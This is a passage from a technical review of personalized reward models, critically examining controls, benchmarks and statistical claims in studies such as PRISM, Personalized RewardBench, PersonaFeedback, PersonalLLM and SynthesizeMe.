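The first control is the artificial population of 60 users whose choices a single shared rule predicted little better than chance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 1,200 answers that varied in ten qualities, such as formatting and confidence. Each user liked some of these qualities and disliked others, and all users judged answers from the same pool. On one split, the weights fitted to a user predicted 91% of that user's choices, while another user's weights predicted 58% of them. Averaged over four random seeds, the user-swap gain was about 40 percentage points.

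For the other control, the researchers planted a preference in PRISM. They took the difference between the model's representations of the two answers in each real pair and replaced its component along one chosen direction with a signal of known strength. Half of the users preferred answers further along that direction, and the other half preferred the opposite. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 0.54 without the signal to 0.83 with it. A user's own fitted direction then predicted 88% of choices, compared with 57% for a single global direction.

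These controls make a simple coding error or a general inability to fit individuals unlikely. They also show that about 15 pairs per user can be enough if the preference is strong.

### What the null result leaves open

The preference planted in PRISM was extremely strong. Its length was half that of a typical difference between two answers. If such differences were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the part along any one direction would usually be about 1/64 of the total length (64 is the square root of 4,096), so the planted preference was roughly 32 times as large as what would normally be there. This comparison is rough because real representations aren't spread evenly. Eldagla and colleagues tested no strength between zero and this one, so the control doesn't show how weak a preference the method could detect.

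The artificial users' preferences were also unusually easy to learn, because these users never contradicted themselves and the researchers discarded pairs on which a user was nearly indifferent. Each artificial user had 240 pairs, about as many as the real users from Community Alignment, so the amount of data can't explain why the method worked on one group and not the other. The difference must come from how strong and consistent the preferences were, or from whether the model could represent them.

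The frozen representation seriously limits which preferences the model can learn. The planted preferences were linear in that representation, which is the only kind the model can learn. For example, Ana might want short answers to household questions and long ones about history. A linear model can learn that only if the representation already encodes the combination of topic and length.

The study also used just one pretrained reward model, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork. Its makers trained it to predict what people in general prefer, so it may have discarded details on which people differ. Eldagla and colleagues found some sign of this when they located eleven concepts in the model's representation. "Safety" and "values" pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.98, where 1 means identical, so it would be hard to use the model to distinguish a user who cares about one from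 a user who cares about the other.

The Community Alignment test could also have missed a small gain. If the models with and without deviations made different predictions on 5% of the 9,010 pairs, the margin of error on the difference in their accuracy would be about half a percentage point. Accounting for the clustering of pairs by user would widen it.

Even with these limits, the null result on Community Alignment is informative, because the dataset's answers were designed to express different values and so gave people a real chance to disagree. They may well have disagreed, but in ways that don't carry over from one prompt to the next, which a personalized model can't use.

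### Do the studies conflict?

These results conflict less than they seem to. Reward Basis Decomposition also beat its baselines, by three points over the pretrained model and six over *LoRe*. But by deleting the deviations, Eldagla and colleagues showed that the improvement had nothing to do with individuals. Without that test, their paper would have looked like another success for personalization.

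The papers on Meta Reward Modeling, Variational Reward Factorization and *PerSPL* report neither this test nor a user-swap test on real users, so the methods' gains could come from knowing the user, better shared functions, or both. The ablations on PRISM and the strong results with few past choices suggest the shared functions contribute a good deal.

The datasets and models differ too. None of those three papers used Community Alignment, and Eldagla and colleagues didn't use the Reddit summaries. PRISM is the only real dataset used on both sides, and the reported gains on it are small, about half a point for Meta Reward Modeling and 1.7 points for Variational Reward Factorization. The half-point gain could easily be consistent with the null result. The larger gain might reflect a difference in method, because Lee and colleagues retrained their whole language model instead of using a frozen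 representation. But their model had only 0.6 billion parameters, and even with personalization it scored below the global model of Cai and colleagues, although the two studies selected their PRISM pairs differently.

Reddit summaries are the most promising place to look for a real effect. In all three studies, both *LoRe* and the study's own method beat the global model on them. The annotators all did the same narrow task, and the models had at least 50 choices from each, so a stable habit, such as preferring longer summaries, would be easier to learn than in open conversation. But there are only 40 annotators, so a few people with strong habits could produce an average gain of one or two points.

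### Personal rankings of chatbots

Garbacea and colleagues also looked for individual differences by ranking 20 chatbots separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users, based on that person's votes. Each user had voted at least 25 times, and users had entered 59 different prompts on average. The researchers then compared each personal ranking with the ranking from everyone's votes, using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

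The paper computes the rankings in two ways. The Elo system, from chess, moves points from the loser to the winner after every vote. Users' personal Elo rankings had an average correlation of 0.43 with the global ranking, and individual correlations ranged from −0.32 to 0.90. The Bradley–Terry formula, fitted to each user's votes, gave an average correlation of 0.04. The paper concludes that a shared leaderboard misleads most users.

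Few votes would produce much of this spread even if everyone had the same taste. With 59 votes and two models per vote, a user sees each of the 20 models about six times. A good model can easily lose four of its six contests. If $s^2$ is the variance of the models' true win rates, $v$ the average variance of a single vote, and $n$ the number of votes per model, the expected correlation between the true win rates and one user's results is approximately

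$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{s^2 + v/n}}$$

The table applies this to users who all share one ranking, with the models' true win rates assumed to be evenly spaced over either a narrow or a wide range.

| Votes by the user | Win rates from 35% to 65% | Win rates from 25% to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 59 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 380 (the most active user) | 0.75 | 0.89 |

The observed average of 0.43 is within the range expected from chance alone. The calculation ignores ties and uses simple win rates instead of Elo scores, so it can't rule out some real differences in taste. But it shows that a correlation far below 1 isn't evidence of such differences.

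Chance would also make the users' correlations vary. With 20 models and a true correlation near 0.43, individual results would have a standard deviation of about 0.2. The observed standard deviation was 0.26, so chance could explain around 60% of the variance, not counting the extra spread from users having different numbers of votes. Some of the rest may reflect what people asked, since a programmer and a novelist could have the same taste in answers and still find different models useful.

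Garbacea and colleagues tested whether the correlations between personal rankings and the global ranking differed significantly from zero. That test can show whether the rankings have anything in common, but to show that tastes differ, they would need to compare the correlations with those expected from the same number of votes if all users shared one ranking.

The drop in correlation from 0.43 to 0.04 with Bradley–Terry reflects the calculation more than the users, because both methods used the same votes, and the Elo scores show that those votes contain information about the shared ranking. Garbacea and colleagues instead suggest that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences. Bradley–Terry estimates are unstable with so little data, since a model that wins all of its few votes has no finite score. Instability alone might not push the correlation so close to zero, so an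 error in the calculation is also possible.

The paper also predicts personal rankings from the topics and style of a user's prompts. Its networks had 35% lower error on Elo scores, and 12% lower on Bradley–Terry scores, than a baseline that predicts the average scores for every user. This is only weak evidence of real differences between users, because the test had just 18 people and the researchers chose the networks' design by its error on the same 18.

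A split-half test would be more convincing. A researcher could randomly split each user's votes into two halves and rank the models from each half. If tastes differ, a user's two rankings should resemble each other more than they resemble the rankings from other users' halves.

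## Benchmarks with constructed users or constructed preferences

Real users' choices are scarce, and nobody knows what share of them even a perfect model could predict. Researchers can avoid both problems by constructing the preferences. If Ana is a simulated user who always picks the shorter answer, the researcher knows her choice on every pair, she never contradicts herself, and she can judge 10,000 pairs in seconds. The researcher can also decide how much she and the other users disagree. *PersonalLLM* treats human judgments as the gold standard but argues that a team can't keep going back to a representative panel of people while it develops a method.

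A model may learn how the researchers built the data instead of what the users want. The size of this risk depends mainly on whether all users judge the same answers or each user judges a separate pair.

### One answer that follows the rubric and one that avoids it

*Personalized RewardBench* gives each user their own pair. It has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, about arts and entertainment, lifestyle, or society and culture. The questions and the users' earlier posts come from LaMP-QA, a dataset for personalized question answering. Each question has a rubric listing about five points that the user wants an answer to cover.

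Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to every question, each within 100 words. For the preferred answer, the prompt listed the rubric points as things the user expects to see. For the rejected answer, it listed points that the user supposedly doesn't want, with an instruction to avoid them. No user chose between the two answers. Both prompts included the user's past posts, so both answers can refer to the user's life, and a model being tested can't identify the preferred one just by looking for personal details.

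Five annotators divided the pairs among themselves and rated every answer from 1 to 5. The researchers had answers in 156 pairs rewritten after the annotators criticized them, and 26 pairs needed a second round. The average ratings over all 2,830 pairs were as follows.

| | Preferred answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.97 | 4.65 |
| Relevance | 4.98 | 4.55 |
| Helpfulness | 4.94 | 4.41 |
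| Fit with the user's rubric | 4.89 | 1.46 |

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy on any single topic, 75.94% on lifestyle questions. Across all three topics, it scored about 75%, ahead of the small reward model InternLM2-7B (71%), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (71%) and GPT-5.1 (68%).

### What 75% means when the model can't see the user

The models in this comparison saw only the question and the answers, without the user's posts or rubric, yet the researchers conclude that current reward models struggle with personalization. Even the methods designed for personalization, such as VPL and PAL, appear in the main results with the scores of their "w/o profile" versions. A model can't adapt to a user it has no information about, so the 75% shows how far a global model can get on this benchmark.

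An evaluator trained only on general quality scored almost as high, at 73.3% on Personalized RewardBench. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to read a question and the candidate answers and write a weighted list of yes-or-no criteria, which a second model applies to each answer. The training data were rankings of ordinary chatbot answers, with no information about individual users.

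An example from the benchmark suggests why. A user asks whether to tell their supervisor that they are bored with their PhD, and the rubric includes communication with the supervisor. The preferred answer suggests talking openly with the supervisor and proposing a change of direction. The rejected answer advises moving the research towards a more exciting field and never says whether to tell the supervisor. Most readers would prefer the first answer regardless of who had asked. The researchers say they chose this example because it was the first item in its topic, not because it was convenient.

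The rejected answers are also somewhat worse in general, by about half a point on helpfulness. The annotators rated rubric fit at the same time, so a poor fit may have pulled down their other ratings. If the difference is real, a global model can use it to identify the preferred answer.

With the true rubric, Gemini's accuracy was nearly perfect. The researchers attribute the gap of more than 20 points to personal preferences that a global model can't guess, but this overstates what the result shows. The rubric was also used to write the two answers, so a judge that has it only needs to check which answer followed it. The judge would do just as well if everybody wanted everything in the rubric.

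Gemini, the best scorer, also wrote the answers, which makes its score harder to interpret. It can't have gained by favoring its own writing, since it wrote both answers in each pair. But it may find the answer it wrote freely more natural than the one it wrote while avoiding the obvious points. It may also be a better judge than the others. Rebuilding the pairs with a different writer would help separate these explanations.

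### Checks for stylistic giveaways

The researchers checked for clues in the writing itself in three ways, first by measuring shared vocabulary. The two answers in a pair overlap considerably, but the preferred answer shares 1.6 to 1.8 times as much wording with the rubric as the rejected one does.

They then trained simple classifiers that had no access to content. One used only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", and the other used five measures such as answer length and punctuation density. The classifiers were right on 61% to 65% of held-out answers. Chance is 50% and the best model scores about 75%, so style alone gives roughly half of the best model's improvement over chance, though the paper treats the result as reassuring. The classifiers were trained on the benchmark's own answers, whereas an off-the-shelf reward model has had no chance to learn which style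 the benchmark favors. Style would matter more for a model trained on pairs made in the same way.

Finally, another language model paraphrased every answer. The accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points, so the models probably weren't relying on particular phrases. But a paraphrase keeps the content, so the rejected answer about the PhD would still leave the question unanswered.

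### Adding the user's history

Off-the-shelf reward models became less accurate when given ten of the user's past posts. These models learned to score an answer to a prompt, and the posts are neither the prompt nor the answer. To use the posts, a model would have to infer what the user wants now from their old questions.

Training with user profiles helped only some models. The researchers used five methods to train models on Chatbot Arena data, with and without profiles, and tested them on the three topics. Profiles raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons with an 8B Llama model, but in only five with a 3B model. The 3B Bradley–Terry model without profiles scored highest in every topic, at 69% to 71%.

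A planner, a separate model that reads the question and the past posts and predicts the rubric, worked better. The researchers trained it on LaMP-QA's training questions, whose true rubrics are available, and gave its predictions to the reward models in place of the posts. The reward models regained the lost accuracy and often scored higher than they did without a profile, but still far lower than with the true rubric.

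It is less clear that the planner inferred anything from the posts. A planner given only the PhD question could easily infer that the supervisor matters. The comparison has three conditions (no profile, raw profile, and planner), but it doesn't include a planner without a profile. Either that condition or a user-swap test, which would give the planner another user's posts, would show whether the posts made a difference.

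### The written-for-the-user shortcut

Personalized RewardBench is a mild case of a more general problem, which is that a global model can score well without using the users' profiles. Suppose Ana often travels for work and Ben has a baby with sensitive skin. A researcher asks a model to answer the wine-stain question for each of them, then pairs each answer with a generic one. Ana's answer explains how to treat the shirt in a hotel sink, and Ben's recommends a fragrance-free detergent. A global model that learns to pick the answer with more personal detail gets both pairs right, and it could do the same for thousands of other users without seeing their profiles.

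The shortcut disappears if Ana and Ben judge the same two answers.

| Answers compared | Ana picks | Ben picks | Best global model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user's tailored answer and a generic one | Tailored | Tailored | 100% |
| The hotel-sink answer and the fragrance-free answer | Hotel sink | Fragrance-free | 50% |

Ana and Ben prefer different answers in the shared pair, so no property of the answers alone can predict both choices. Writing answers for particular users is therefore harmless as long as the other users judge them too. *PAFO* (2026), a study of fairness between users, has a dataset of this kind. Each prompt comes with four answers in different styles and one plain answer, and the 500 simulated users fall into five types with different preferences.

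When every simulated user judges every pair in a shared pool, the researcher can calculate exactly the highest score a global model could get. This isn't possible when each user judges different pairs, because each pair then has only one verdict. Sharing a pool doesn't make users disagree, though, and a global model will still score well if they all prefer the same answers.

### Constructed personas with human labels

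In *PersonaFeedback*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) combined invented users with human annotators. They generated 1,700 personas from 20 real profiles, each with a background, a personality and habits such as diet and travel, and selected 200 for the test. About half of the 8,298 test cases use questions that a language model wrote for a particular persona. The rest use questions from a public collection of Chinese chatbot conversations, each matched to a suitable persona.

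A model answered each question three times: with the relevant parts of the persona, with 80% of the persona hidden, and with no persona. Nine annotators picked the answer that best suited the persona and was most helpful, and the majority's choice was labeled correct. An easy pair contains the correct answer and one that is more generic or doesn't fit the persona.

For the other levels, four models rewrote the answers into versions of similar quality, and the nine annotators judged random pairs of these versions. Tao and colleagues sorted the pairs by Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. They labeled pairs above 0.6 medium and pairs between 0.4 and 0.6 hard, and discarded the rest.

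The hard pairs may not be very hard for people. If nine people judge a pair and chance agreement is 50%, a unanimous vote gives a kappa of 1, an 8–1 vote gives 0.56, and a 7–2 vote gives 0.22. By that calculation, the annotators agreed unanimously on every medium pair and split 8–1 on every hard pair.

The table gives accuracy on the questions written for a persona. The last two rows show the accuracy of choosing the answer that another reward model rates higher on a single quality, either verbosity or helpfulness.

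| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, the best model overall | 90.6% | 76.5% | 69.1% |
| INF-ORM 70B, the best reward model overall | 85.2% | 75.9% | 70.2% |
| Verbosity rating alone | 84% | 70% | 61% |
| Helpfulness rating alone | 78% | 71% | 65% |

On the easy pairs, choosing the longer answer works almost as well as using the best reward model. This is an example of the written-for-the-user shortcut, since an answer that addresses someone's circumstances is usually longer than a generic one. The shortcut helps less on the medium and hard pairs, where both answers come from the same pool of rewrites. Even on those pairs, GPT-4.1 scores only four to six points higher than the helpfulness rating, partly because the annotators had to weigh helpfulness as well as fit.

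Tao and colleagues conclude the opposite from a different calculation. Across all the answers, neither verbosity nor the other four qualities correlated much with being chosen, so they argue that personalization is distinct from these qualities. But this calculation pools answers to different questions. A long answer to a complicated question can be rejected for a longer one, while a short answer to a simple question is chosen. The answers have to be compared within each pair to show whether the wordier one tends to be chosen.

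They also trained small reward models on 10,000 pairs in which GPT-4o-mini had always written the preferred answer with a persona and the rejected answer without one. They report that this improved scores on personalized benchmarks, but it is also the kind of training that would produce a global detector. As written, their training formula gives the model only the query and the answer, with no separate input for the persona.

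On this benchmark, the language models were consistently more accurate with the full persona than without it. When they were given only retrieved pieces of the persona's history, they did about as well as with no information about the persona. Personalized RewardBench gave a similar result for raw posts, so in both studies an explicit statement of what the user wants was more useful than material from which a model might infer it.

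Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did no better than ordinary chat models. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 79.9% overall, and its chat model GPT-4.1 scored 80.0%. Both are older models, and newer ones may differ.

### The user's own writing as the preferred answer

In *PersRM-R1*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used real people but inferred their preferences from their writing. The model scores two texts by how well they match a sample of one author's writing. The preferred text is either something else by the same author or the author's text with five or six words replaced by synonyms. The rejected text comes from another author or from a language model, which either imitates the original author or writes something deliberately unpredictable.

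The data come from 50 news writers and from 21 people who wrote in several genres, including emails and essays. Li and colleagues first trained a 7B model to imitate a larger model's analyses, then gave it a point whenever it scored the author's text higher. The model reached 93.8% on news and 94.6% on the mixed genres, about the same as Llama 3.1 70B without special training (94.3% on both). On genres absent from its training data, such as blogs and chat logs, it scored 92.3%.

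Ordinary reward models scored 63% to 69%, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that these models can't recognize personal differences. But they score one response to one query at a time, apparently without seeing the author's sample. Their above-chance scores suggest a shortcut here too. Some of the rejected texts are machine-written, and the model that generated the unpredictable ones was told to avoid logical consistency, so an ordinary reward model can score them lower without knowing anything about the author.

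The task may also be easy for a model that does have the sample. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o rate, from 0 to 10, how similar texts were to the author's sample. Other texts by the same author averaged 9.4, imitations 5.9 and texts by other authors 3.9. If individual ratings stay close to those averages, a model that picks the more similar text would nearly always be right.

The test is also small, with 334 standard pairs from only five authors, about 67 each. If the model's successes on the same author's pairs had a correlation of 0.05, the margin of error for an accuracy of 94% would be about five percentage points, compared with 2.5 if they were independent.

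The test measures whether a model can recognize an author, and a larger sample wouldn't change that. None of the authors chose between the texts, so their writing reflects their preferences only if people like to read what they would have written themselves. That is plausible for a chatbot that drafts Ana's emails but much less so for one that answers her questions, because she could write long, chatty emails and still want one-line advice about a stain.

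### Simulated users who judge the same answers

Barreto and colleagues had all their simulated users judge the same pool of answers, which rules out the shortcut. The answers came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with 60,829 training pairs and 985 test pairs in the version they used. They defined 13 measurable features of an answer, such as its length, its share of adverbs and how many words it repeats from the prompt. Each user either likes or dislikes each feature, which gives 8,192 possible users, and picks the answer with the better total score across the features. For example, one user might like adverbs and alliteration but dislike long sentences.

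The personalized model learned 32 shared functions from the choices of 60 users, without being given the 13 features. It then fitted weights on those functions for each of 500 new users. An unpersonalized model scored 62.6%.

| Choices from each new user | Accuracy of the personalized model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

With five choices or fewer, the personalized model did worse than the unpersonalized one, even though these users never contradict themselves. Five choices are compatible with many combinations of 13 likes and dislikes.

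Barreto and colleagues also fitted each new user's weights to the internal representation of the unpersonalized model. With ten choices per user, this scored 62.9%, practically no improvement. They conclude that a model trained without distinguishing between users doesn't represent what those users disagree about. The same limitation could help explain Eldagla and colleagues' null result on Community Alignment. The evidence isn't decisive, though, because ten choices are very few for fitting 1,024 weights.

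Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, both from 2024, scored close to chance when their prompts included ten of the user's choices. Barreto and colleagues suspect that the models ignored the examples and used their default standard for a good answer, which has little to do with vowels or adverbs. When the simulated user preferred the more helpful answer, as rated by GPT-4, both models scored 62% to 64%, and Gemini did no better with examples than without.

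These users can test whether a method learns from choices, but real people don't choose a chatbot's answer by its share of vowels. Barreto and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which existing reward models, all trained on human preferences, acted as the users. They used eight reward models on UltraFeedback and ten on PersonalLLM's answers. In each round, one reward model was the new user and the others supplied the training choices.

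The reward models acting as users mostly agree, because each reflects an average over many people. Barreto and colleagues therefore kept only the pairs on which at least three of them disagreed with the majority. With eight users, the most uneven split left is 5 to 3, so a global model can't average more than 62.5%. With ten users, the limit is 70%. The filter guarantees room for personalization to improve accuracy, but accuracy on these pairs doesn't measure how often users disagree. It is still more direct than PersonalRewardBench's filter because it selects pairs on which the users themselves disagree.

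With 50 choices from the new user, the personalized model matched or beat the unpersonalized one in most rounds. Barreto and colleagues expect a larger advantage with real people, because averaging has removed much of people's disagreement. But real people are less consistent than reward models, which would reduce the advantage.

### How realistic are mixtures of reward models?

Ten reward models make only ten users. PersonalLLM creates as many as a researcher wants by mixing them:

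$$R_u(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w_{u,b}\, R_b(x,y)$$

Here $R_b$ is the score from reward model $b$, and $w_{u,b}$ is the weight that user $u$ gives it. The weights are random draws from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that add up to 1. Its one parameter, $\alpha$, controls how varied the users are. A very small $\alpha$ gives nearly all of a user's weight to one reward model, so users fall into ten groups. A large $\alpha$ spreads the weight evenly, so users have similar preferences.

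Each prompt has eight answers, all from strong language models, so that differences in quality don't determine which one a user prefers. The researchers compared their simulated users with a common alternative, in which a reward model scores answers on behalf of 500 written personas. The most popular answer was the favorite of a majority of the simulated users on only about half the prompts, but of a majority of the personas on nearly 90%. On roughly 60% of prompts, at least five of the eight answers were each the favorite of at least one simulated user, compared with 30% of prompts for the personas.

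Simulated users who disagree more don't necessarily disagree in the ways real people do. To check this, the researchers had the simulated users answer opinion-survey questions and compared the distribution of their answers with that of the US public. The match scored 0.839, where 1 would be identical, higher than any language model scored in the original survey study. But a weak model can also score high on this scale. For individual demographic groups, the simulated users scored 0.81 to 0.84, while ada, a small early GPT-3 model, scored 0.79 to 0.83. A matching distribution also doesn't show whether any one simulated user has a combination of opinions that a real person would hold.

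PersonalLLM does not claim that its users closely resemble people. It compares its benchmark to ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs whose tasks, such as telling 120 dog breeds apart, were unrealistic but still led to better vision systems. The comparison is weak because ImageNet's labels describe what is in real photographs, while PersonalLLM's describe the preferences of ten reward models, each trained to predict what people in general like.

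## Can a language model predict a given user's choice?

Giving a language model information about a user usually makes its predictions of that user's choices a few percentage points more accurate, but sometimes makes them no more accurate. The main tests compare the model's pick with the user's recorded choice. They differ mostly in whether the model is given demographic facts, a written persona or a few past choices.

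### Judging from demographic facts

By 2024 researchers were already using personalized judges, mostly without checking them against real users. To test such judges, Dong and colleagues, in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, gave GPT-4 and three other models facts such as a person's age, education, religion and country, and asked which of two answers that person would choose. GPT-4 was right 73% of the time on PRISM and 64% of the time on OpinionQA, a collection of Americans' answers to Pew Research Center surveys. The "GPT-4" was probably GPT-4o, the only GPT-4 model whose version the appendix gives.

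The OpinionQA figure is hard to interpret because Dong and colleagues don't report how accurate a predictor would be if it always chose the more popular answer. The test used 15 questions with two possible answers and 200 respondents each. If the more popular answer had 65% support on average, that predictor would beat GPT-4 without any information about the respondents. They do report 57.5% for a judge that saw only the question and no persona, so the demographic facts added six points.

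Two other datasets gave 95% and 59%, but on a different task, identifying which of two texts a person had written. The dataset that gave 95% consists of Reddit posts that reveal facts about their authors. Someone who remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school, for example, is probably around 50. The dataset that gave 59% consists of reactions to upsetting news articles, which people of all backgrounds react to in similar ways.

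Dong and colleagues also tested whether other people could predict a user's answers better than GPT-4. Thirty American crowd workers read the personas for 300 OpinionQA items and guessed the answers, with three workers per item. The majority's guess was right on 63% of items and GPT-4's on 62%, a difference of three items. Individual workers were right 60% of the time.

These guesses are third-person labels, whereas first-person labels come from the person concerned. Researchers often use third-person labels to evaluate personalized chatbots. The guesses on these items were wrong more than a third of the time, so matching their accuracy is a low standard for a judge. The near-tie also suggests that the personas limited accuracy more than the judge did.

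### Persona sparsity

Dong and colleagues call this limit persona sparsity, meaning that the facts in a persona may have little to do with the choice. For example, you can't infer what someone likes to drink from the fact that they are a doctor, or Ana's preference for one-line answers from her age and country.

To test this, they removed facts from the personas. The totals below combine GPT-4's correct predictions at all levels of certainty.

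| Facts in the persona | OpinionQA | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| All (ten for OpinionQA, nine for PRISM) | 63.4% | 72.7% |
| Education, location and ethnicity | 61.2% | 70.6% |
| Religion only | 58.8% | 72.7% |
| None | 57.5% | 68.5% |

On OpinionQA, accuracy fell steadily as facts were removed from the persona. On PRISM, a persona with only religion worked as well as one with all nine facts. The four-point gap between having a persona and having none may therefore have little to do with what the persona contained. It could come from the different prompt, or from chance, since the judge's answers varied from run to run. Demographics seem more useful for predicting political opinions than for predicting which chatbot answer someone will like.

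### Stated certainty as a filter

If a persona is uninformative, a judge could flag its prediction as a guess. Dong and colleagues had each judge rate its certainty from 1 to 100 and kept only the predictions rated above 80.

| GPT-4's predictions | PRISM | OpinionQA |
|---|---|---|
| High certainty | 91% correct (120 pairs) | 80% correct (480 items) |
| Low certainty | 70% correct (871 pairs) | 60% correct (2,535 items) |

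The certainty filter raises accuracy on PRISM to 91% (the underlying count, 108 of 120, gives 90%), but it discards 88% of the pairs. The share of predictions that pass the same threshold also varies widely between models. On OpinionQA, Cohere's Command R+ made only two high-certainty predictions on 3,015 items. Nearly all of GPT-3.5's predictions were high-certainty, and they were no more accurate than the rest.

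A more serious problem is that selecting pairs by certainty can favor easy pairs over well-understood users. When the persona contained only the user's religion, GPT-4 was still highly certain about 92 PRISM pairs and got 88% of them right. It could hardly have inferred so much about users' tastes from religion alone, so one answer in those pairs was probably better for almost anyone. An evaluation restricted to such pairs would barely distinguish a personalized model from a global one.

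The filter worked better on OpinionQA. When the persona included only religion, the number of high-certainty items fell from 480 to 10, as it should if certainty depends on how much the persona reveals. To check on any dataset whether certainty reflects the persona or just easy pairs, a researcher could score the high-certainty pairs again without a persona. If accuracy hardly changes, the filter has selected easy pairs.

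Dong and colleagues also report that GPT-4 scored higher than the crowd workers on high-certainty items, 79% to 71%. GPT-4's score is based on 48 items and the workers' on 42, and the margin of error on the difference is about 18 points.

### How SynthesizeMe learns from past choices

A user's past choices should be more relevant than demographics, but they don't show why the user made them. Ana may have picked the short answer about the wine stain because she was in a hurry, or because she found the chemistry in the other answer boring. SynthesizeMe, which Ryan and colleagues published with PersonalRewardBench, tests guesses about her reasons against her other choices. It uses the first half of her data for training and the next fifth for validation.

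1. **Guess reasons.** For each training pair, the language model sees the prompt and both answers but nothing about Ana. It suggests why she might prefer one answer and predicts her choice. If the prediction is wrong, the method discards the reasoning.
2. **Keep the reasons that predict other choices.** The method repeats the first step on ten random subsets of the training pairs. It puts each surviving set of reasons into a prompt and keeps the set that best predicts Ana's validation pairs.
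3. **Write a persona.** The model condenses the winning set into a short description of Ana. Ryan and colleagues tuned the instructions for this step automatically on other PRISM users.
4. **Select examples.** The model predicts the training choices again, this time with the persona in its prompt. After ten trials, the method keeps the past choices that work best as examples. The final prompt contains both the persona and these examples.

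The weak point is the small amount of validation data. A typical Chatbot Arena user has only one or two validation pairs. With one pair, every set of reasons scores either 0% or 100%, so many of the ten sets will tie. A typical PRISM user has about four validation pairs. A set of reasons that predicts no better than chance would get all four right one time in 16, and among ten independent sets like this, there is a 48% chance that at least one would get all four right.

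The personas also tend to be generic. PRISM participants had written down what they wanted from an AI, so Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each persona matched its user's statement. Personas written by Llama 3.3 70B matched their own user's statement 56% of the time and a randomly selected user's statement 46% to 47% of the time.

Different models can write conflicting personas for the same person. For one PRISM user, Llama 3.3 70B described someone who appreciates detailed information, while Gemini 2.5 Flash described someone who dislikes verbose explanations. Both could be partly right, since the user might want detail in recipes and brevity elsewhere, but a judge given one persona would favor different answers than a judge given the other.

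### Examples, personas and demographics compared

Ryan and colleagues tested these prompts on PersonalRewardBench, which excludes pairs that five LLM judges agree on. They also tested a "memory" prompt, modeled on ChatGPT's memory feature, that lists up to five insights from each past conversation.

| Information about the user | Chatbot Arena, 8B / 70B judge | PRISM, 8B / 70B judge |
|---|---|---|
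| None | 53.7 / 56.7% | 52.8 / 54.4% |
| Demographics | – | 54.1 / 53.9% |
| Memory | 58.1 / 57.6% | 54.2 / 54.2% |
| Persona | 57.4 / 53.7% | 53.7 / 53.8% |
| Examples | 55.1 / 62.0% | 54.9 / 57.8% |
| Persona and examples | 57.9 / 62.0% | 53.3 / 57.0% |

With the 70B judge, the whole gain came from the examples. The judge did slightly worse with the persona alone than with no information about the user, and adding the persona to the examples didn't help on either dataset. The 8B judge benefited more from personas on Chatbot Arena. Its best results, 61.6% and 55.2%, came from examples plus a persona written with instructions that Ryan and colleagues had tuned for the 70B model. With a 3B judge, SynthesizeMe improved accuracy by less than a percentage point.

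Ryan and colleagues conclude that past choices are more useful than demographics. On PRISM, the 70B judge was 3.9 points more accurate with examples of a user's past choices than with demographics, which were no better than no information about the user. The 3B judge is an exception, scoring 55.0% with demographics and at most 52.2% with SynthesizeMe. The prompts may explain part of that difference. The judge gives an immediate verdict with the demographic prompt but reasons first with the others, and a small model may reason badly enough to lower its accuracy.

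The P-GenRM paper by Zhang and colleagues compares more kinds of information, using OpenAI's o3 as the judge on a 15% sample of PRISM.

| Information about the user | Accuracy of o3 |
|---|---|
| None | 62.4% |
| The user's description of themselves | 63.2% |
| Demographics | 63.3% |
| The user's weights for qualities such as factuality | 63.6% |
| Persona inferred from past choices | 64.0% |
| The user's stated wishes for how an AI should behave | 64.2% |
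| Persona, stated wishes and weights together | 66.2% |

Past choices again beat demographics, but only by 0.7 points. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures, so the ranking of the individual sources means little. Combining the sources worked best, which suggests that they aren't entirely redundant.

Zhang and colleagues also used P-GenRM's instructions to have o3 write a new persona and criteria for each prompt. Compared with SynthesizeMe, this raised o3's accuracy on PersonalRewardBench from 67.7% to 69.1% for Chatbot Arena and from 58.5% to 63.9% for PRISM. The instructions also have a place for the user's stated wishes, which PRISM recorded and Chatbot Arena did not. That could explain why the gain was so much larger on PRISM, so adapting the persona may not account for all of it.

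### Recounting the 4.4-point gain

The SynthesizeMe abstract reports that the method improves a judge's accuracy on Chatbot Arena by 4.4%. This is the percentage-point difference between the full method (61.97%) and the memory prompt (57.57%) with the 70B judge. The gain over a judge given no information about the user is 5.3 points.

The judges' percentages on the Chatbot Arena test all fit a total of 568 verdicts, or two for each of its roughly 284 pairs. One verdict per pair doesn't fit, because the memory prompt's 57.57% would be 163.5 correct verdicts out of 284. Out of 568, the full method was right in 352 and the memory prompt in 327, so the main reported gain is 25 verdicts, equivalent to 12.5 pairs.

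The likely reason is that each judge saw every pair in both orders. Ryan and colleagues describe doing this in their appendix for the filter that built the benchmark, but they don't say whether they did it in the test. They used settings that make the Llama models give the same output each time, so half-correct pairs could have come from reversing the order but not from repeating the same comparison.

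The published margin of error for the judges, about four points, is what the usual formula gives for 568 independent verdicts. But those verdicts cover 284 pairs, each judged once in each order, and two verdicts on the same pair are not independent. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, the strengths of a GPT-6 judge's preferences in the two orders had a correlation of 0.65 to 0.72. If whether a verdict was correct in the SynthesizeMe test had a correlation of 0.7 between orders, the margin would be 5.3 points. If the second verdict always repeated the first, the margin would be 5.8 points, the same as for 284 independent verdicts.

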